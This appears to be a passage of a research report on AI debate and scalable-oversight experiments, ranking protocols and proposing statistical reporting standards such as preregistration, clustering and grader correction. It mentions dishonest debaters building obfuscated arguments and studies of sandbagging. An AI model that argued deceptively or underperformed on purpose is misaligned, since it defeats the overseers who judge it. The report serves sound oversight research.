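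| Ranking | For | Against | Null or unclear | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over assigned consultancy | Michael (human debaters), Khan, Kenton, Rahman, Pallavi Sudhir, Fleming; slightly, the GSM8K repeat | none | Michael (GPT-4 debaters) | Holds |
| Debate over open consultancy | Elasky, three pairings | Kenton, hidden-text tasks and weaker judges on closed tasks | Elasky, two pairings; Elasky and Nakasako | Depends on the task and the models |
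| Debate over the judge alone, hidden text | Khan, Kenton (three judges), Fleming | none | Kenton (Gemma 7B) | Holds |
| Debate over the judge alone, no hidden text | People in two studies; GPT-5.2; GPT-3.5 before correction | Khan, nine of ten benchmarks; Kenton (two judges); some small models | Kenton (Gemini Pro 1.0); Pallavi Sudhir; the GSM8K repeat | Likely for people, no general ranking for models |
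| Stronger debaters give better verdicts | Khan; Kenton, hidden-text tasks; the Llama 3 training study; *Debate with Sandbagging* | none | Claude 2 project; Kenton, closed tasks; the GSM8K repeat | Likely with hidden text, unsupported without |
| More rounds help | *Debate with Sandbagging* | Khan (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | Khan (GPT-4-Turbo), Kenton | No benefit shown for model judges |
| Full debate over one critique | Gemini training study, weakened judge | none | Elasky, three pairings | No benefit shown without training |
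| Collaborative over adversarial exchange | One study, two weak judges | The same study, GPT-4 as judge | none | Unconfirmed |
| Improved weak-to-strong methods over plain fine-tuning | Burns; Wen, best method | Wen, second method on code | EleutherAI; Wen, Claude Sonnet 4 | Works in places, not reliably |

The best-supported ranking places debate above assigned consultancy. It has held across different judges, debaters, datasets and companies, and Fleming reproduced it with 40 questions. It is also one of the easiest rankings to establish, because assigned consultancy is a weak baseline.

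Debate's lead over the judge alone on hidden-text tasks is equally well supported but less informative. A judge who can't read the story has almost nothing to go on, so nearly any honest information would help. The size of the lead is still interesting.

All the evidence that debate outperforms open consultancy comes from one team, and the evidence against this comes from filtered transcripts. That team has since added a mathematics setting, which broadens its results but isn't an independent replication. The comparison should be a priority for replication because open consultancy is closer to how people would use an adviser.

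The row on stronger debaters lists four positive and three null results, but sorting the studies by task removes most of the conflict. When the debaters argue about a text hidden from the judge, stronger debaters find better quotations and judges benefit. The exception is the Claude 2 project, whose debaters never saw each other's arguments. No study without a hidden text has found that stronger debaters help judges, although those studies had few debaters and noisy ratings. The existing results therefore don't rule out that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate, which is the worry that motivates Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*.

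The evidence for collaborative exchange comes from a single team and depends on assumptions about the advisers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes that they generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Its proof that collaboration beats debate for weak judges also requires their confidence to match their accuracy. If such an adviser is wrong and reads a good argument, it will usually change its mind, so the judge has little left to do. The paper says that debate and its own protocol are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but it doesn't test this. An adviser that never gave up a false answer would be a harder test of the new protocol, because the protocol's advantage comes from advisers agreeing.

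None of these rankings covers obfuscated arguments, which have worried debate's inventors for years. In such an argument, a dishonest debater builds a long chain of plausible steps that contains an error, and the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Irving, who co-proposed debate in 2018, says that later oversight experiments, with or without debate, have been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He wants more experiments with people and datasets built to provoke it. Short stories are poorly suited to this because a debater who has the text can usually refute a lie with one line from it.

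## What better reporting would require

Most of the weaknesses in these experiments have known remedies. Since 2024, statisticians and government institutes have published much advice on evaluating language models, and nearly all of it applies to comparisons between oversight protocols. They disagree mainly about how to handle small samples and multiple tests.

### What the guidance recommends

Miller's paper, the usual starting point, recommends the clustering, pairing and repeated sampling described earlier. It also recommends working out in advance what size of effect an experiment could detect, and reporting the number of questions and clusters beside every score. Readers of Khan's human trial would then see at once that its 953 judgements covered only 47 questions.

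Two of Miller's practical tips suit model judges. If a judge answers without reasoning first, researchers can record the probability it gives each answer instead of sampling one verdict, which removes some noise without extra samples. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to get steadier results. At temperature zero, a judge that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on one question and 0.4 on another would score 1 and 0, so its scores would vary more between questions.

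These standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the resulting intervals are too narrow in small samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst for scores near 0% or 100%. If a judge gets 15 questions out of 15 right, the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval, one alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 80% to 100%. With 75 right out of 100, the choice hardly matters, since the usual interval is 66.5% to 83.5% and the Wilson interval is 65.7% to 82.5% (this report's calculations).

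For paired verdicts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that this method performs worse above about 125 questions, and prefers a simpler interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each count of disagreement. In the invented comparison of 128 questions near the start of this report, debate won 20 disagreements and consultancy won 7. The Bonett–Price interval for the gap is +2.1 to +17.9 points, and the ordinary one is +2.4 to +17.9. The choice of method matters for a course project with 15 questions but very little for the larger studies.

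Both papers warn against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100, and Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem with F1 scores. Elasky and colleagues bootstrapped macro-F1 on 120 puzzles, so those intervals may be slightly too narrow. Widening them by a tenth would raise the p-value for the Opus pairing from 0.003 to about 0.007, still below its Holm threshold of 0.017.

*Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a set of talk slides from 2025, criticises Miller's approach more broadly, calling the paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". It argues for fitting one regression model to all the data instead of calculating a separate standard error for each score. Two government bodies favour models of this kind. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, mixed-effects models tested on results from 22 language models often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods,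 but required more assumptions. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version from the UK AI Security Institute.

These hierarchical models use partial pooling, which moves each estimate towards the average of similar ones. Suppose debate leads by 12 points with one judge, with a standard error of 4, and by 4 points on average across judges. If the true lead varies between judges with a standard deviation of 3 points, the pooled estimate for that judge is

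4 + 9/(9 + 16) × (12 − 4) = 6.9 points

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that a pooled model needs no correction for multiple tests, but Arawjo recommends correcting, using more powerful methods related to Holm's. Pooling makes chance results less extreme, but how much depends on the spread between judges, which nobody can estimate well from four judges. It also doesn't guarantee a particular rate of false positives. Holm's correction over a declared family of tests is easier to check when there are four or five pairings, but the pooled model is probably better when there are twenty.

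Conferences have asked for less. The paper checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture. The rule's wording barely changed between the checklists reproduced in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) and *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). It's a good rule, but authors can comply by writing "variation across questions" and still claim that debate helps weak judges in general.

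*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers the most complete recent guidance. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, and builds on NIST's draft of voluntary practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network recommends power analysis, separate questions for tuning and for final results, and full logs of what the models and graders wrote. It calls preregistration best practice, but does not say which of these steps evaluators with little money should prioritize.

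### Correcting the grader

Several recent papers explain how to correct for a model judge's mistakes. These corrections are for models that grade something without an answer key, such as Claude Opus, which labelled whether judges had checked a critic's claims in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. When a debate experiment has an answer key, the judge's mistakes are what the researchers set out to measure, so correcting them would remove the result.

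A correction is still necessary when a grader agrees closely with human graders. In Arawjo's simulations with scores from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest for most measures when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small consistent bias looks significant when the grader has little random error.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random sample of the items that the model graded. In its simplest form,

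corrected average = model's average on all items + (people's average − model's average on the sample)

If the model averages 70% overall and 72% on the sample, and people average 64% on the sample, the corrected figure is 62%. Arawjo's software doesn't report a result with fewer than 15 human labels.

Another method, from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), uses the grader's error rates:

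true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the grader labels as such, and specificity is the share of other items that it correctly excludes. For the gpt-oss pairing, the labelled rate of checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate. If sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, the true rates would be 90% and 26%, a larger fall. But if sensitivity were only 60% in debates, with specificity still at 90%, the true rate there would be 42% (this report's calculations).

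Researchers need human labels from both protocols. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a similar problem when one set of labels is used for several models, and notes that the corrected figures are unstable when the set is small. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the grader's biases and the main effect in one statistical model, so it doesn't need a separate correction step.

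### A standard for protocol comparisons

Each item in this proposed standard addresses a weakness that an earlier section found or a mistake that its design made possible.

| What to do | What it prevents | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the main comparison, baseline and score in advance | Switching to an easier baseline, or from accuracy to macro-F1, after seeing the results | An afternoon |
| Declare the family of tests | Treating p = 0.037 for one judge as a finding when three other judges had the same test | None |
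| Compare protocols on the same questions | Mistaking an easier set of questions for a better protocol | None |
| Cluster by question, story and judge | Counting five judgements of one question as five independent results | None |
| Vary prompts and model pairings, and report the spread | Publishing a 14-point gain that another prompt cuts to 7 | Moderate, or low if only the judge's prompt changes |
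| Train with several seeds | Ranking four training methods on one run each | High |
| State the minimum detectable effect beside any null | Reading "not significant" on 15 questions as "no effect" | None |
| Hold back a fresh dataset | Tuning a protocol to stories that happen to suit debate | Moderate |
| Release transcripts and individual verdicts | Leaving outsiders unable to find a filtering error or rerun the judge | Low |

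Preregistration covers the first two items. Researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data, so readers can distinguish predictions from patterns the team noticed afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template in which researchers record exact model versions, word-for-word prompts, the main outcome and its test, rules for excluding responses, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers register a plan earlier, before they build the evaluation.

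To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

Researchers running a debate experiment should also register how they will score verdicts that their software can't read. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the prompt for gpt-oss-20B, the software could read only 87% of its debate verdicts. At that rate, a judge that is right on 80% of its readable verdicts scores 80% if the researchers drop the unreadable ones and about 70% if they count them as wrong.

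Registered plans can include decisions that depend on early results. For instance, a team could commit to using a harder set of questions if judges working alone score above 90% in a pilot. The team would have to set this rule before seeing the debate scores.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. This split suits getting the best out of one model, but it's poorly suited to comparing protocols. With 400 questions, it leaves 80 to 120 for the final comparison. If two protocols lead to different verdicts on a fifth of questions, the minimum detectable effect is then 11 to 14 percentage points. Tuning on 100 questions and testing on 300 reduces it to about 7 (this report's calculation). The Network acknowledges that the number of questions in each set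 matters more than the percentages.

Holding back part of a dataset protects against prompts that suit particular questions by luck, but if the whole dataset suits debate, the reserved questions will too. A team that develops its prompts on short stories should therefore keep a different kind of material for the final test and look at it only once.

### Spending 1,000 questions

Suppose a team can afford 1,000 questions, each with one debate and one open consultancy. It could ask all of them with one model pairing and one prompt, or ask 100 on each of ten combinations of pairing and prompt. Which choice gives a better estimate of debate's general advantage depends on how much the gap varies, so the example needs three inputs:

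- The two protocols lead to different verdicts on 20% of questions. This gives a variance of about 0.20 × 100², or 2,000 squared points, per question.
- The true gap varies between pairings with a standard deviation of 7 points. The five gains that Elasky and colleagues measured have a variance of 59, and about 10 of this is sampling noise, which leaves 49.
- It varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, or a variance of 9. This comes from the three cases in which they changed only the judge's prompt.

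The last two are this report's estimates, and they are rough. They use macro-F1 instead of accuracy, and the five pairings worked on two different tasks. Assuming that the sources of variation are independent, the contributions to the variance of the average gap are:

| Design | Questions and transcripts | Pairings | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one pairing, one prompt | 2.0 | 49.0 | 9.0 | 7.7 points |
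| 100 different questions on each of ten pairings, each with its own prompt | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 points |
| 100 different questions on each of ten combinations, from five pairings with two prompts each | 2.0 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 points |

Spreading the questions over ten pairings cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds. Even with unlimited questions, the single-pairing design would have a standard error of √58, or 7.6 points. The usual formula gives only 1.4 points for 1,000 questions.

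Each combination should use new questions. If all ten used the same 100, any question that happened to suit debate would count ten times. If a quarter of the 2,000 came from lasting differences between questions and the rest from chance in each session, reusing the questions would raise the first term in the table from 2.0 to 6.5 and the standard error from 2.8 to 3.5 points.

The single-pairing design is still better for a claim about one pairing, because the spread-out design has only 100 questions per pairing, which gives each pairing's estimate a standard error of 4.5 points.

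Setting up a new pairing also takes work. If the setup costs as much as s questions, the best number of questions per combination is about

√(s × 2,000/58)

With s = 100, this is 59 questions. The same budget then covers six combinations with about 67 questions each, and the standard error is 3.8 points, still half that of the single-pairing design.

Researchers who can't find ten pairings can still sample more prompts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats prompt templates as a sample from a wider population and uses a small number of trials to estimate how much they vary. In human experiments, the number of judges and stories matters in much the same way. Asking one question about each of 100 stories will usually reveal more than asking five about each of 20.

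### The model and the results paragraph

A mixed-effects model can account for all these sources of variation at once. Let D be 1 for debate and 0 for consultancy. Then

log-odds of a correct verdict = α + β × D + (q + s + j + p + m) + D × (s′ + j′ + p′ + m′)

α is the overall level for consultancy, and β is debate's general advantage. The plain letters represent how easy each question, story, judge, prompt and pairing makes the task under both protocols. The primed letters represent how much each story, judge, prompt or pairing favours debate. The software estimates a variance for each of these letters.

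The primed terms matter most for the error bar on β. Leaving out m′, for example, limits the claim to the pairings in the experiment. Researchers can add a term for how much debate's advantage varies by question if they ran several sessions per question under each protocol. With one session each, the model can't separate that term from chance.

In the ten-combination design, every pairing has its own prompt, so the data can't separate the two. One letter, c, replaces both. If each question comes from a different story and the judge is part of the pairing, the model shrinks to

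log-odds of a correct verdict = α + β × D + q + c + D × c′

A β of 0.48 raises accuracy from 65% to 75%, but from 90% to only about 94%. Authors should therefore also report the gap in percentage points, calculated by averaging the model's predictions over questions and combinations.

A simpler analysis gives nearly the same answer here. Calculate the gap for each combination and treat the ten gaps as the data. Suppose they are +18, +2, +11, −5, +15, +7, +21, −3, +10 and +4 points. Their average is 8.0 and their standard deviation is 8.7, so the standard error is 8.7/√10, or 2.7. With ten values the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96. A results paragraph based on these invented numbers could read:

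> Debate was 8.0 points more accurate than open consultancy (95% interval 1.8 to 14.2, p = 0.017). This was the only primary comparison in the registered plan. The estimate averages ten combinations of model pairing and prompt, each tested on 100 different questions from 100 different stories, and the interval treats the combinations as the sample. The gaps ranged from −5 to +21 points. Their standard deviation was about 7 points after subtracting sampling noise, so the gap for a new combination could plausibly lie between −10 and +26. Adding a rebuttal round changed accuracy by +0.5 points (−3.1 to +4.1), and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 points. The pilot tried six prompts on 50 questions that are not included in these results. Judges gave no readable verdict in 1.2% of sessions, and these were counted as wrong. The transcripts and individual verdicts are public.

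The prediction for a new combination is the most useful number in the paragraph for someone deciding whether to use debate. It shows that a protocol with a clear average advantage can still do harm with a particular pair of models. Even this design needs a true general gap of about 9 points to have an 80% chance of detecting the main effect (this report's calculation).

### Objections

The most serious objection to a stricter standard is that human debates are slow to run and training runs can be expensive to repeat. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary notes that a single task in some agent evaluations can cost hundreds of dollars. Requiring ten pairings and five seeds from every team would mostly reduce the number of experiments. Teams with one pairing or one seed should still publish, as long as they limit their claims to what they tested.

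Researchers disagree about whether cheap experiments need to be registered in advance. Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate people in economic experiments, argue that when a run costs a dollar "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because a team can try hundreds of versions and report one. Vaccaro's argument is stronger when applied to debates with model judges, where a new prompt takes minutes to test. For human debates, the expense already limits how many versions a team can try.

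Companies sometimes retire models before anyone has tried to repeat an experiment that used them, and they can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Full logs help, because researchers can give the old transcripts to a new judge even after the debater model is retired. Including at least one pairing of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, would make a direct replication possible later.

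Strict plans could discourage exploration. Elasky and colleagues discovered how much their baseline depended on the prompt only because they read transcripts, and any sensible standard would allow that. They could report the discovery as exploratory and then register a test on new pairings, where a second success would be much more convincing than the first.

Checklists could also become formalities. A team could explore freely, find a version that works, and register only that one. The question about pilot work in Vaccaro's template makes this harder to do without lying, but it can't stop someone who lies. Published code doesn't solve the problem either, because it contains only the final version. Publishing individual verdicts is harder to treat as a formality because readers can recalculate the results from them, as the correction to Fleming's consultancy average shows.

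*Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists reported that preregistration led to more stress and longer projects, but still recommended it. It also notes that AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration. Vaccaro points out that preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also choose riskier hypotheses.

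A small project can do six of the nine items: registering the main comparison, declaring the family of tests, using the same questions for every protocol, clustering, stating the minimum detectable effect, and releasing the verdicts. With 40 questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 20 points, and a team that writes this down may decide to drop two of its four protocols and ask more questions instead. Any remaining money is probably best spent on saving the transcripts and running the judge again with a second prompt. This requires no new debates and gives a first idea of how much the result depends on the prompt's wording.
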